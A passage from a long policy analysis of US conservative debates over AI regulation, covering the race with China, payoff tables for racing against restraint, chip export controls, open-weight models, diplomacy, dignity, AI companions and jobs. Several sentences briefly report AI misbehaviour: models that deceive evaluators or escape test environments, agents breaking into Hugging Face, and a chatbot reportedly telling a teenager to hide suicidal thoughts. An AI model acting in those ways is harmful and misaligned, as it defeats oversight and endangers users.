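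Thierer and Thielman of R Street rely on the claim about regulation when they warn that the Sanders-Casar bill would damage national security. So do Swanson and Richards when they write that a patchwork of state laws would "grind America's competitive edge to a halt". But Chinese companies came this close while Washington imposed almost no binding rules on frontier models, so their progress is hard to blame on American regulation. They also had to pass a security assessment in China before offering a chatbot to the public. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites a report that this requirement held back Baidu's ERNIE Bot for about six months. Rules clearly can cause delay, and China might have caught up faster without them.

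Swanson and Richards do not expect China to slow down and describe calls for a pause as "at odds with the imperative to stay ahead of our global adversaries". Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology thinks neither the US nor the Chinese government wants to slow development. In War on the Rocks' *Triumph or Procrastination?*, he adds that Beijing suspects American talk of safety is a way to keep China in second place.

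China recognizes some of the same dangers. In *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*, published in The Indian Express, the analyst Poe Zhao explains that an official Chinese framework now lists risks from models that improve themselves, deceive evaluators or break out of test environments. However, the framework is only guidance. China's binding rules apply to companies that offer AI to the public, and they don't give independent evaluators an ongoing presence inside laboratories.

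The premise that China would not reciprocate is therefore probably true for now, but a Chinese official could say the same about the United States. At a summit in Shenzhen in November, Trump said his government opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

AI companies use the race argument too. In March 2025, OpenAI warned the White House that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024, where most witnesses came from the technology industry. She found that participants dismissed alternatives to their preferred rules as anything from infeasible to anti-American.

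### Abiri's reply

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, grants for the sake of argument that the two countries are racing. He asks whether deregulation would then make either of them safer. He calls the policy of giving up safety rules for speed the "Regulation Sacrifice", and says that it makes sense only if three things are true:

1. A burst of speed produces a lasting lead.
2. Safety rules slow companies enough to matter in the race.
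3. Getting there first adds more to national security than hasty development takes away.

Abiri cites Stanford's 2025 AI Index as evidence against a lasting American lead. On a website where people compare chatbots' answers, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. The gap narrowed even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing power as China, and almost twelve times as much private AI investment in 2024. Abiri attributes the narrowing to falling costs, published models and researchers who take their knowledge with them when they change jobs.

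These figures are old, and people comparing everyday answers may not notice differences that matter in research or hacking. The general point still holds, but it also helps the other side. If a rival can close a gap within months, the United States cannot win the race permanently, but it could also lose its lead by pausing for a year. Abiri also has no good answer to the possibility that AI will speed up its own development. He relies on the history of nuclear weapons, chemical weapons and biotechnology, which could not do this.

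Abiri's evidence that safety rules need not slow companies comes mostly from other industries. Britain's financial regulator set up a "sandbox" in which firms test new products under supervision, and approvals there took 40 percent less time than usual. In the United States, the median review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months before 1992 to about 9.9 months recently, after Congress passed laws to modernize the process. Both examples compare slower regulation with faster regulation, so they show that good design and enough staff can greatly reduce delay, but not that a regulated company moves as fast as an unregulated one.

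He is most persuasive on security. If AI capabilities spread within months, a country that rushes to build a model capable of designing weapons may soon face enemies who have stolen the model, copied its methods or downloaded a similar one. Rules on security and testing would make theft and accidents less likely, which would protect the lead that supporters of the race want to keep.

Abiri also considers the claim that democracies must build AGI first so that it reflects democratic values. He replies that arriving first does not make a system safe. The same reply, taken further, leads to the argument that a race to an uncontrollable system has no winner:

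1. If nobody can control a superintelligent system, it gives no advantage to the country that built it.
2. Countries in a race have less time to make sure they can control what they build.
3. Therefore a race makes it more likely that both countries lose.

Jim Harper of AEI would reject this because he thinks even an uncontrolled AI would have no reason to harm anyone. Others think such harm is possible but very unlikely. The disagreement over how likely it is matters more than what either side believes about China.

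### When racing pays

Suppose the United States and China must each choose between racing and restraint, and that each outcome has an invented value. If both show restraint, each gets 6. If one races alone and keeps control of its AI, it gets 10 and the other gets 0. If both race and keep control, neither gains a lead and each gets 4. If either country races and loses control, both get −10.

Now suppose a race has a 5 percent chance of ending in a loss of control. A country that races alone has an expected payoff of 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−10) = 9. The same calculation gives the other payoffs, with the American payoff first in each pair.

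| 5 percent chance of losing control | China shows restraint | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States shows restraint** | 6, 6 | −0.5, 9 |
| **United States races** | 9, −0.5 | 3.3, 3.3 |

Here the United States does better by racing whatever China does. If China shows restraint, the United States gets 9 by racing and 6 by showing restraint. If China races, the United States gets 3.3 by racing and −0.5 by showing restraint. China faces the same choice, so both race and get 3.3, although each would get 6 if both showed restraint. Both would still gain from an agreement that each could enforce, but trust alone would not be enough.

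If the chance of losing control is 30 percent, the game changes.

| 30 percent chance of losing control | China shows restraint | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States shows restraint** | 6, 6 | −3, 4 |
| **United States races** | 4, −3 | −0.2, −0.2 |

If China shows restraint, the United States now does better by also showing restraint, because it gets 6 instead of 4. Mutual restraint is stable, since neither country gains by breaking it. But a race is also stable, because a country that expects its rival to race still gets −0.2 by racing and −3 by showing restraint. With these numbers, the United States should show restraint only if it is at least 58 percent sure that China will too.

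With these values, racing is the better choice whether or not China can be trusted, as long as the chance of losing control is below 20 percent. Past that threshold, China's intentions become very important. The threshold also depends on how bad a loss of control would be. If it meant extinction, valued at −1,000, mutual restraint would become stable at a probability of only 0.4 percent.

Restraint is best for the United States, even if China races, when joining would add more danger than advantage. Suppose the chance of disaster is 30 percent with one country racing, but a second racer would make both cut corners. If this raises the chance above 50 percent, the United States does better by staying out. Someone who thinks a hurried race would probably end in disaster should therefore support restraint whether or not China holds back.

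The game leaves out a lot, including that most regulation is not "restraint" in the game's sense. Complying with California's SB 53, for example, would delay a company's model by a few weeks at most. With a lead of several months, the United States can adopt many such rules without losing its lead, even if racing is the right policy. The race argument is much stronger against the Sanders-Casar pause, which has no fixed end.

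### Selling chips or withholding them

People who agree that the United States must stay ahead of China still disagree over whether to sell China chips. Training and running advanced AI takes huge numbers of specialized chips, and the American company Nvidia designs most of the best ones. One side wants strict export controls to keep these chips from China, while the other wants to sell China some of them so that Chinese companies depend on American technology.

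Supporters of export controls argue that computing power is one of the few ingredients of AI that a government can keep from a rival. Ideas spread through papers and people, but chips are physical goods made in a handful of factories. About 600,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips were in Hong Kong this autumn, waiting to enter mainland China. Each can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Run together at 40 percent of that speed for 90 days, they would perform about 1.9 × 10²⁷ operations, almost 19 times the threshold for a frontier model in the California and New York laws. Few companies could use so many chips on a single model, but the figure gives a rough idea of how much computing power Chinese developers would gain.

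McGuire also argues that strict export controls on chips, chipmaking equipment, cloud computing and AI models would widen the American lead, which would let Congress regulate AI at home without giving China the advantage. If he is right, conservatives who favour export controls have less reason to oppose safety rules.

Supporters of chip sales to China argue that a ban would turn Chinese chipmakers into the competitors it is meant to prevent. Chinese companies that cannot buy from Nvidia must buy from Huawei and other domestic chipmakers, which then have the money and customers to improve. If Chinese companies can buy American chips, their engineers will keep writing software for those chips, and switching later will be expensive. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in July 2025 that he wanted Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's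 export controls, said in January 2026 that selling the H200 under conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", as quoted in Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). American chipmakers could also spend the revenue from Chinese sales on research.

AEI scholars who write about chips mostly favour export controls, as does Michael Sobolik, a China specialist at the Hudson Institute. ITIF leans against them. It estimated in November 2025 that American chipmakers would lose about $77 billion of sales in the first year if they were cut off from China completely, though that estimate includes all kinds of chips and assumes a much broader ban than most supporters of controls want. Ball's AI Action Plan combined the two approaches, proposing to export American AI to allies while enforcing controls on China more strictly. At Heritage, Swanson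 objects to a different kind of control, the June order that cut off foreign access to Anthropic's models.

Events in 2026 weakened the case for selling AI chips to China. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, which is two generations behind Nvidia's best chips, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. The January rule limited Chinese sales to half the number of chips sold to American customers and required independent tests. A 25 percent tariff applied as the chips passed through the United States. By 11 May the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but Lau and colleagues report that none had shipped.

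Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's product family in the three months to 25 October. But the Chinese government held back approval for large-scale imports because it wanted to depend less on American technology, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. On 17 November Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping the licensed chips, without giving a reason.

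China's reluctance suggests that supporters of sales are right that dependence on American chips would be a weakness. It also suggests that their plan will not work, because a government that sees the weakness can refuse the chips. There is demand in China, where several large internet companies obtained about 10,000 H200s each. But the government may let in just enough chips to help its AI companies while it builds up its own chipmakers, which would give the United States very little of the dependence it wanted.

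The argument that sales to China fund research also looks weak at present. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule against using overseas data centres to give Chinese companies access to advanced chips. An investment bank forecast that this could cost Nvidia at least $44 billion in revenue next year. But Nvidia's interim chief executive said the rule would not reduce total revenue, because other customers were waiting for the chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). If Nvidia can sell all its chips elsewhere, sales to China pay for little extra research. That could change when supply catches up with demand.

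Export controls also have problems. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model that rivalled OpenAI's o1 on weakened chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier controls, and Abiri thinks that scarcity pushed Chinese engineers to become more efficient. Smuggling also undermines the controls. In November the Commerce Department restricted exports to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based Nvidia customer that faces allegations of helping to supply banned chips to China. But imperfect controls can still leave a rival with far fewer chips than it wants.

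### The bills in Congress

In early December 2026 Congress was close to writing stricter controls on chip sales into law. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that leaders of both parties agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence bill, and that the last committee chairman who had to approve the plan did so on 3 December. The package still has to pass, although Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

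| Bill | What it would do |
|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Bar sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell for at least 18 months, and limit Chinese firms' remote use of advanced chips abroad |
| Chip Security Act | Require a way to track the location or inventory of advanced chips sent abroad |
| MATCH Act | Restrict chipmaking equipment from foreign companies such as ASML, after talks with allied governments |

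The OVERWATCH bill has changed a good deal since January, when a House committee approved it by 42 votes to 2. That version would have given Congress 30 days to block certain export licences (Kasanmascheff 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). Lau and colleagues reported on 1 December that an updated version would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips, whereas Eastland later reported a ban of at least 18 months. Trump has repeatedly said that China should not have the Blackwell chip, which is a generation ahead of the H200. As Eastland describes it, the bill would therefore mainly turn existing policy into law and leave H200 sales to the administration.

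A year earlier, Nvidia and the White House had persuaded Congress to drop a milder measure that would have given American customers priority over Chinese ones in buying AI chips.

Nvidia and other companies had called chip tracking untested and perhaps technically impossible. Yet just before Huang testified to the Senate on 3 December, Nvidia announced that it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to track their chips with its software. Tracking could also help with the problem in the first game, where both countries would benefit from an agreement but neither could enforce one. Abiri points out that AI development takes place in commercial data centres and is much harder to monitor than nuclear weapons. Knowing where the chips were would help governments check compliance with a limit on large training runs. This would work only for chips with tracking, so it becomes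 less useful with every Chinese company that switches to Huawei.

### Chinese open-weight models

The Chinese models Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2 are a problem for everyone in this debate because anyone can download them. Export controls cannot recall a published model, and American safety rules do not bind its developers. Xi Jinping has encouraged other countries to use open-source AI and offered to help developing nations build their own AI capabilities. In New Delhi he proposed an open-source community for the BRICS, a group of large emerging economies.

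Swanson concludes that the United States should have fewer rules. He writes that a month after the June order, cheap Chinese models "may nearly match" the cyber capabilities of Anthropic's Fable. If they did, the order gave American defenders only one extra month. But Swanson offers no test results, and a delay is more useful if China is further behind. If China were seven months behind, software companies could repair many of the flaws that a new model can find before Chinese models caught up.

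Deregulation would also do little to change why customers choose these models. They are cheap, and a company can run them on its own computers and adapt them as it likes. No federal law stops American developers from offering the same today, but many prefer to keep their best models closed because they earn more that way or think it safer.

Supporters of export controls argue instead that Chinese developers trained these models with the chips they could get, so fewer chips should mean weaker or later successors. A shortage also limits how many customers Chinese companies can serve from their own data centres. But controls have almost no effect on the spread of existing models, because an American or Brazilian company can run them on Nvidia chips it already owns.

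The remaining option is to publish more American open-weight models, which the AI Action Plan encouraged. This is the most direct answer to Xi's offer, because governments and companies that want to run a model themselves could choose an American one. The objection is that publication is irreversible and that anyone with a model's weights can cheaply remove its safety training.

The strength of this objection depends on what people can already download. An American model no more capable than Kimi K3 adds little danger, because someone who wants to misuse it could use Kimi K3 instead. Publishing a model as good at hacking as Mythos would add much more danger, unless a Chinese company had already done so. A sensible rule would let American companies freely publish models no more capable than the best already available, and require tests for dangerous capabilities in more capable ones. The rule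 would loosen whenever Chinese companies published something better. That is uncomfortable, but a stricter rule would mostly restrain Americans without keeping the capability from anyone.

### The US-China dialogue

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start new talks on AI safety. At their Washington summit in September, the two governments agreed to a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting dangerous AI incidents. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said it would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

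Zack Cooper of AEI called the September summit "pageantry and procrastination", but he was judging the whole visit, which also covered trade and Taiwan, so this may not be his view of the AI talks. In June, Swanson and Richards had rejected "global governance with China" and called for safeguards under American control. A channel for reporting accidents falls far short of global governance, so someone who shares their view could still support one. Former American officials gave a reason to support it in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), arguing that the talks would help Washington learn about China's progress and weaknesses.

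Specialists outside the conservative institutes expected modest results. Bresnick doubted the incident channel would be useful, because China struggles to share information and communicate in a crisis. He thought the dialogue might at least help each side understand the other's position. McGuire said the summit's limited results might be close to the most that present relations allow, but that talks could still build some confidence.

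A working US-China channel for AI incidents would need more regulation at home. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo says each government would first have to require its large AI companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to share. His example is an AI agent that breaks into websites in either country, much as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The United States has no such federal requirement, but the FRONTIER Act would create one. A conservative who opposes all new reporting rules because of China would therefore also make it harder to learn of a Chinese accident in time.

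Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act alone in "major military actions". Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes a vaguer account from China's official news agency, which said Xi had called on both countries to make sure AI "remains under human control". Joe Biden and Xi had agreed in 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement Bessent described covers much more, but neither country has an obvious way to check whether the other is keeping to it. Chips remained in dispute, and The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the two leaders expect to meet again in Miami in December.

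## Human dignity, family and work

The agreement that Bessent described in Shenzhen was about keeping people in charge of weapons. Many religious and family-minded conservatives worry more about what AI does in peacetime, when it works as its makers intend. They want limits on it whether or not it could ever cause human extinction. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Human beings have a worth that machines lack.
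2. Technology forms people's characters as well as giving them what they want.
3. Companies are poor stewards of human flourishing.
4. The state may protect children, families and livelihoods.
5. Therefore the state may limit AI that harms them, even if AI never threatens humanity's survival.

Joel Thayer, a senior fellow at the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), gives the fullest version in *Human Flourishing in the Age of AI*, which AFPI published in August 2026. Adam Thierer, who defends permissionless innovation, is at R Street.

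### Persons and machines

Most of these writers start from a religious premise. Swanson and Richards, of Heritage's Center for Technology and the Human Person, open their paper with statements by Pope Leo XIV. In one, the Pope warns against confusing access to data with intelligence, which he thinks involves a person's openness to the ultimate questions of life. In Christian teaching, people have worth because God made them in his image, not because they are intelligent. Thayer also draws on Aristotle and the Declaration of Independence. He defines flourishing as the free use of a person's natural powers to pursue goods such as truth, love and wisdom, and he thinks people need families, churches, neighbourhoods and a nation to flourish.

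A non-believer can accept a version of this, such as Kant's view that people have dignity because they can reason about right and wrong. But a machine might one day reason about right and wrong too. The religious version avoids that difficulty, though it gives people outside the religion little reason to agree.

The premise leads these writers to reject transhumanism, the aim of using technology to surpass the human body and mind. In Compact's *Conservatives Must Resist AI Accelerationism*, Owen Yingling accuses Republicans of "immanentizing a digital eschaton", or trying to build heaven on earth with computers, a version of the complaint conservatives once made about communism.

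Thayer claims in *AI must serve human flourishing* (Washington Examiner, 2026) that transhumanists dominate the AI industry, but his evidence is thin. He writes that Sam Altman expects people to abandon their bodies and upload their minds, but the remark he quotes in the AFPI paper only predicts superhuman AI, genetic enhancement and brain-machine interfaces. He mentions that Google co-founder Larry Page called Elon Musk a "specist" for preferring humans, and that the investor Peter Thiel hesitated when asked whether the human race should survive. Neither Page nor Thiel runs an AI laboratory. Transhumanism clearly has some rich and influential sympathizers, but these remarks do not show that it guides AI companies' decisions.

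The same premise makes these writers doubt that a machine could ever be a person. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws against treating AI as a legal person. Such laws are useful because they make it harder for a company to blame its chatbot for harm that the company should pay for, but they cannot settle whether an AI system could suffer.

None of this is yet a reason to stop superintelligence, so the case for limits has to come from the other premises. If human worth does not depend on intelligence, people keep all of it when something more intelligent is built, just as a person with a severe intellectual disability has the same worth as a physicist.

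### Character, companies and the state

Thayer's main example of how technology forms character is flattery. A chatbot that always agrees with its users keeps them talking, but it also gets them out of the habit of dealing with friends and neighbours who disagree. Swanson and Richards worry about schooling. They think AI could be the best educational tool ever made, but that it will fail children if it replaces reading, writing and thinking.

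On this premise, superintelligence could do harm even if it were perfectly obedient, because people who never need to think may stop thinking. Chess is a counterexample, since it is more popular than ever even though computers have beaten the best players since the 1990s. People seem to keep up skills they enjoy for their own sake, but may give up those they use only for the results, such as mental arithmetic.

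Thayer also fears that AI will draw people away from religion. He cites a survey of about 203,000 people in 22 countries, in which those who attended services weekly scored 7.67 on a flourishing scale and those who never attended scored 6.86. But healthy people with many friends also find it easier to attend, so the survey cannot show how much of the difference is due to religion.

The premise about companies rests on their incentives. Thayer argues that companies answer to their shareholders and that their public promises are not credible. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, partly over safety processes, and he returned within days. But Thayer also praises AI that finds cancers earlier, which companies build for profit. The premise is most convincing when a company earns more by holding people's attention than by helping them, or when users are too young to judge the product.

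Thayer is less consistent about who controls AI. He writes that everything a model does reflects its developer's moral choices, but also that developers cannot control "the monster they created". The first claim fits today's chatbots fairly well. If the second were true of superintelligence, giving the developers better values would not be enough.

Thayer says the state should protect the conditions in which people can pursue a good life, without dictating what a good life is. He relies on Brad Wilcox, a sociologist at the Institute for Family Studies, who finds that stable families with married parents do better in health, education and employment. Wilcox and Grant Martsolf applied this concern for families to AI in a May 2025 essay for Compact, "How AI Will Harm Working-Class Families". Oren Cass, the founder of American Compass, had similarly argued in his 2018 book *The Once and Future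 Worker* that policy should aim above all at a labour market in which workers can support strong families and communities.

### Magnifica Humanitas

Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, is dated 15 May 2026, 135 years to the day after Leo XIII's *Rerum Novarum*, which dealt with workers in the Industrial Revolution. An encyclical is a letter of papal teaching and has no force in American law, but this one gave conservatives an authority on AI who belongs to neither Silicon Valley nor the Democratic Party.

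The Pope writes that humanity must choose between a new Tower of Babel and a city where God and humanity live together. In the biblical story, people try to build a tower that reaches heaven, and God scatters them. Readers can easily see superintelligence in the tower, but a legislator could not use the image to decide which AI systems to ban.

Thayer and Heritage's Swanson and Richards use the encyclical for different purposes. Thayer takes its choice between tower and city as support for guardrails. Swanson and Richards quote a passage in which the Pope calls "adequate regulatory tools" necessary but adds that the issue is not limited to regulation. They say this resembles their own warning against acting first and asking questions later. The resemblance is not very close, because the Pope can consider regulation insufficient without wanting to delay it.

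Thayer welcomes the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic as a sign that the government will not simply trust AI companies. But someone who cares about human dignity might well want the limits that Anthropic had refused to drop, on mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Thayer replies that no company should dictate the terms of war, which is a job for the federal government, including Congress. That is a reasonable view about who should decide, but it leaves open whether Congress should impose those limits.

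### The Washington Examiner's debate

In May 2026 the Washington Examiner began a series of debates among conservative think tanks. Its editor, Peter Laffin, wrote in *The right way forward* (2026) that he hoped for something like the "fusionism" that grew out of conservative quarrels in the 1950s. Fusionism combined the libertarians' means, limited government, with the traditionalists' end, a virtuous life. AI strains this settlement because some traditionalists no longer believe that limited government leads to a virtuous life.

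In *Trusting the market on AI isn't conservative. It's dangerous* (Washington Examiner, 2026), Thayer argues that conservatives have always made exceptions to free markets for the sake of families, wages and national security, and that markets depend on rules such as antitrust law and consumer protection. A few companies control the best AI models and the computers needed to compete with them, and he thinks waiting would repeat the mistake made with social media, where late regulation let a few companies entrench themselves. He wants targeted rules on transparency, accountability and fair access. He argues against a libertarian who would do nothing at all, which is not quite fair to Thierer, who would enforce existing law.

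No essay in the opening round replied directly to Thayer. The others, listed in the Washington Examiner's *The Right Way Forward* (2026), mostly concern subjects such as tariffs, housing and industrial policy. Rachel Greszler of Advancing American Freedom, the group founded by Mike Pence, comes closest to a reply, arguing that a truly pro-worker conservatism trusts individuals, families and communities to make their own decisions. Thayer wants to protect the same families and communities, but he doubts that they can defend themselves against the companies without help.

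The Washington Examiner published a more pointed rival essay a week later, outside the series. In *Don’t let government pick winners and losers on AI* (2026), Jon Decker of American Commitment, a free-market advocacy group, accuses Anthropic of seeking regulation to keep out competitors. He also argues that in a market, people who dislike one chatbot's politics can switch to another, whereas a federal standard would impose the regulators' politics on everyone. Switching is a good remedy for the biased AI that Thayer fears, at least for adults who want neutral answers, but a poor one for the flattery he also fears, since a customer who enjoys flattery will not switch.

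Juan Londono of Cato defended light-touch regulation in the Washington Examiner on 29 May by pointing to the early internet. No regulator thirty years ago foresaw how many small businesses would sell online, and he thinks stricter rules would have been disastrous. He may well be right about those businesses, but a rule on children's social media accounts would not have forced them to close.

Another conservative reply accepts that technology forms character but denies that the government can do much about it. Ben Sasse, a former Republican senator who has a terminal illness, told a Manhattan Institute audience in May that America's problems are mainly ones of "habits, love, and community". In the speech, which City Journal published as *Habits for Americans in an Age of Disruption*, he advises parents rather than Congress. Parents do matter more than Congress here. But a mother who takes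 away her son's phone also cuts him off from friends who still have theirs, so parents may need a common rule to do what most of them already want.

### AI companions for children

Free-market critics can object that dignity is too vague to legislate by. They can argue that companies should know in advance what the law forbids, and that an official with power to forbid whatever is undignified could forbid almost anything. The bioethicist Ruth Macklin called dignity "a useless concept" in 2003 because she thought that in medical ethics it meant only respect for persons or their autonomy.

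AI companions, chatbots that play the part of a friend or romantic partner, are a good test of this objection. Common Sense Media, a group concerned with children and technology, found in 2025 that 72 percent of American teenagers had tried one. Thayer describes the case of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself. By Thayer's account, ChatGPT had told him to hide his suicidal thoughts from his family.

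Evidence about typical users is weaker. Thayer cites a four-week randomized trial in which some features, such as voice, slightly reduced loneliness, while heavy daily users were lonelier. The researchers did not control how much people used the chatbots, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. The trial also included only adults.

Legislators have nevertheless written clear rules that judges can apply without defining dignity. A 2025 California law requires companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who mention suicide, and to remind children every three hours that they are talking to a machine. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal went further that October with a bill that would ban companions for minors and require companies to check users' ages. Senator Blackburn prefers a general duty to prevent foreseeable harm. *America Needs One Rulebook for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published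 by her office, compares it to the duty that makers of coffee pots and operators of theme parks already have. This duty is vaguer than California's rules, but courts have long experience with duties of care.

Companion chatbots are harder to define. Raine was using a general-purpose chatbot, so a ban limited to companion apps might not have covered it. But a ban on every chatbot that can act as a friend would also rule out the patient tutor that Swanson and Richards hope for. Governor Newsom vetoed a stricter California bill in 2025 partly because he feared it would keep minors from using chatbots at all. Age checks also burden adults, who must prove their age.

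Some free-market writers accept special rules for children. The Washington Examiner's *Why both parties must step back to let AI innovate* argues that the government should keep out of the way, except on the safety of "children and seniors". A libertarian can accept rules for children because they cannot properly consent to risks. Companies may also act without a new law. Character.AI, a leading AI companion company, stopped open-ended chats for under-18s in November 2025, although bereaved parents had already sued it.

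So far the case against AI companions rests mostly on harm. The arguments from harm and from flourishing would lead to different conclusions if, say, a good trial found that companions left teenagers as safe and happy as before but with fewer human friends. The argument from harm might then give no reason to forbid anything, but Thayer would still object because he thinks friendship is part of flourishing. The critics would be right that a legislature has no good way to decide how many friends a teenager needs. Thayer's preference for parental oversight mostly avoids this problem, since parents can make that judgment for their own child.

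### Job loss

The objection is stronger when it comes to work. Thayer warns that automation threatens 294,000 long-haul truckers, 710,000 administrative assistants and 630,000 cashiers. The trucking estimate dates from 2018 and the other two from 2023, so they are weak evidence about today's AI. The three total about 1.6 million jobs. American employers lay off or dismiss roughly that many people in an ordinary month, and most of them find other work.

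But the national total can hide a lot of local damage. Swanson and Richards point out that globalization made the country richer while badly hurting particular industries and towns, and they admit that conservatives did not plan well for it. AI may also eliminate entry-level jobs. Jon Stokes, co-founder of an AI company, writes in Blaze Media's *Silicon Rebellion* (2026) that his firm no longer hires junior programmers because AI does their work and nobody has time to train them. If most firms do the same, it is unclear where they will find senior programmers in twenty years.

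Swanson and Richards think that a future without work, paid for by a universal basic income, would almost certainly be dystopian, because meaningful work contributes so much to happiness. Sasse also opposes a basic income, and expects the fight over it to be much bigger than the one over Obamacare. Research partly supports Swanson and Richards, since unemployment makes people unhappier than the lost income alone would explain. But many retired people are content without a job, so the harm may come partly from being out of work when others expect you to have a job.

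Agreeing that work has dignity does not make it easy to say which jobs the law should protect. In his first Examiner essay, Thayer wants machines to take over dangerous or dehumanizing tasks, such as bomb disposal, deep mining, nuclear cleanup and coding. But many programmers like coding, and trucking, which he worries about losing, is far more dangerous than coding. Crashes involving large trucks kill about 5,000 Americans a year. Legislators could therefore appeal to dignity either to ban driverless trucks or to require them.

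Thayer also wants tax incentives and procurement standards favouring AI that helps workers over AI that replaces them. But the same product can do both, and a tax official could not tell which would happen when a buyer claimed the credit. Software that reads X-rays, for example, could help a hospital's radiologists see more patients, or it could replace some of them by the next year.

A more workable policy would be to stop favouring machines in the tax code. In 2020 the economists Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated that American taxes on labour were at least 25 percent, compared with about 5 percent on software and equipment. Congress could narrow that gap without deciding which jobs are dignified, and free-market groups that want government to be neutral would have some reason to support the change. Employers could also give workers longer notice of layoffs.

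These measures would do little if superintelligence could perform nearly all work more cheaply than people. A person who thinks work is essential to a good life therefore has a reason to stop superintelligence even if it poses no risk of extinction. Swanson and Richards do not draw that conclusion. They think it more plausible that work will change radically without making people obsolete, and they oppose a pause because of China. Thayer wants guardrails but also wants the United States to keep its lead in AI.

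### The Pro-Human Assembly

Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, want to slow AI down. On 15 September 2026 both spoke against technology "oligarchs" at the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington and called for urgent legislation, the Hindustan Times reports. At about the same time, Trump was posting on social media that people who wanted a slowdown were "treasonists".

The alliance had been forming since January, when about 90 people met secretly at a Marriott hotel in New Orleans. *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026), a Verge report republished by the Institute for Family Studies, describes church leaders and conservative academics meeting with trade unionists and progressive organizers. The Future of Life Institute, an AI safety group, published the result in March as the Pro-Human AI Declaration. According to AFP's *Left, right and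 faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026), the declaration contains 34 principles under five themes, including human control, the concentration of power and corporate accountability.

The Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* shares much of Thayer's language about dignity, families and human flourishing. But its principle headed "No Superintelligence Race" is hard to reconcile with his wish for American dominance. Signatories agree only with the "spirit" of the principles, so a signature does not prove support for any particular bill. Bannon's position is clearer, because in October 2025 he signed a statement from the institute calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until the public wants it and scientists broadly agree that it is safe.

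Bannon told Stokes that AI's makers were "summoning the demon", but he said the basic question was whether "the tech bros" or the American people run the country. Sanders also cares most about who holds power. Stokes suspects that this is the real reason both sides bring up data centres' water use, which he puts at about 0.2 percent of the nation's freshwater consumption. He has a stake in the debate because his company depends on AI, but he takes the complaints about electricity and jobs seriously.

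Thayer and the Heritage authors also distrust large technology companies. They differ from the Assembly's two leading speakers mainly in wanting AI development to continue quickly, with protection for children and families. They would also find it hard to support Sen. Bernie Sanders's bill, which his office says directs the United States to seek international agreements against superintelligence. Swanson and Richards want safeguards under American control.

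Some religious conservatives distrust both the AI companies and the government oversight proposed to restrain them. In an article reprinted by The Patriot Post (2026), a writer for The Washington Stand, a Christian news site, describes the dispute over AI as a battle over authority and resents how much of it a few companies already hold. But he also warns that giving federal officials power to approve AI models would make the danger worse. Sanders wants a new federal department with that power. Bannon and Sanders can share a stage because they have the same opponents, but their supporters would have to agree on who should govern AI before they could pass a law together.

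On the day of the Assembly, Vice President J.D. Vance offered a way around that problem by saying that companies "building Frankenstein" should stop voluntarily. The Hindustan Times notes that they would probably need an antitrust exemption to stop together. Congress would then have to exempt the largest AI companies from some of the law that Thayer wants it to enforce more strictly.

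## Funding, staff and independence

Joel Thayer distrusts AI companies because they answer to their shareholders. Think tanks depend on donors, and each side of the AI debate accuses the other of speaking for its donors. Opponents of regulation attribute the alarm about AI to donors tied to effective altruism, a movement that seeks to do the most good and whose members often rank an AI catastrophe among the worst threats to humanity. Supporters of regulation say the AI industry funds the opposition.

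Outsiders can't see why a scholar holds a view, so a useful definition of independence has to rest on things they can check. An institute is more independent if it names its donors and the amounts they gave, if its staff publish work that those donors dislike, and if it held its positions before it received the money. Even an institute that does well on all three may depend heavily on a donor. Donors look for people who already agree with them, so a company could decide which scholars have a salary without ever changing anyone's mind.

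### What the law makes public

A charity must publish an annual tax return, Form 990, that lists its income, spending and senior salaries. It reports its large donors to the tax authorities but may remove their names from the public copy. Organizations in this debate that are not charities follow different rules.

| Kind of organization | Examples | What the public can learn about the money |
|---|---|---|
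| Charity, 501(c)(3) | Heritage, Cato, FAI | Total income; donors' names only if the charity chooses to give them |
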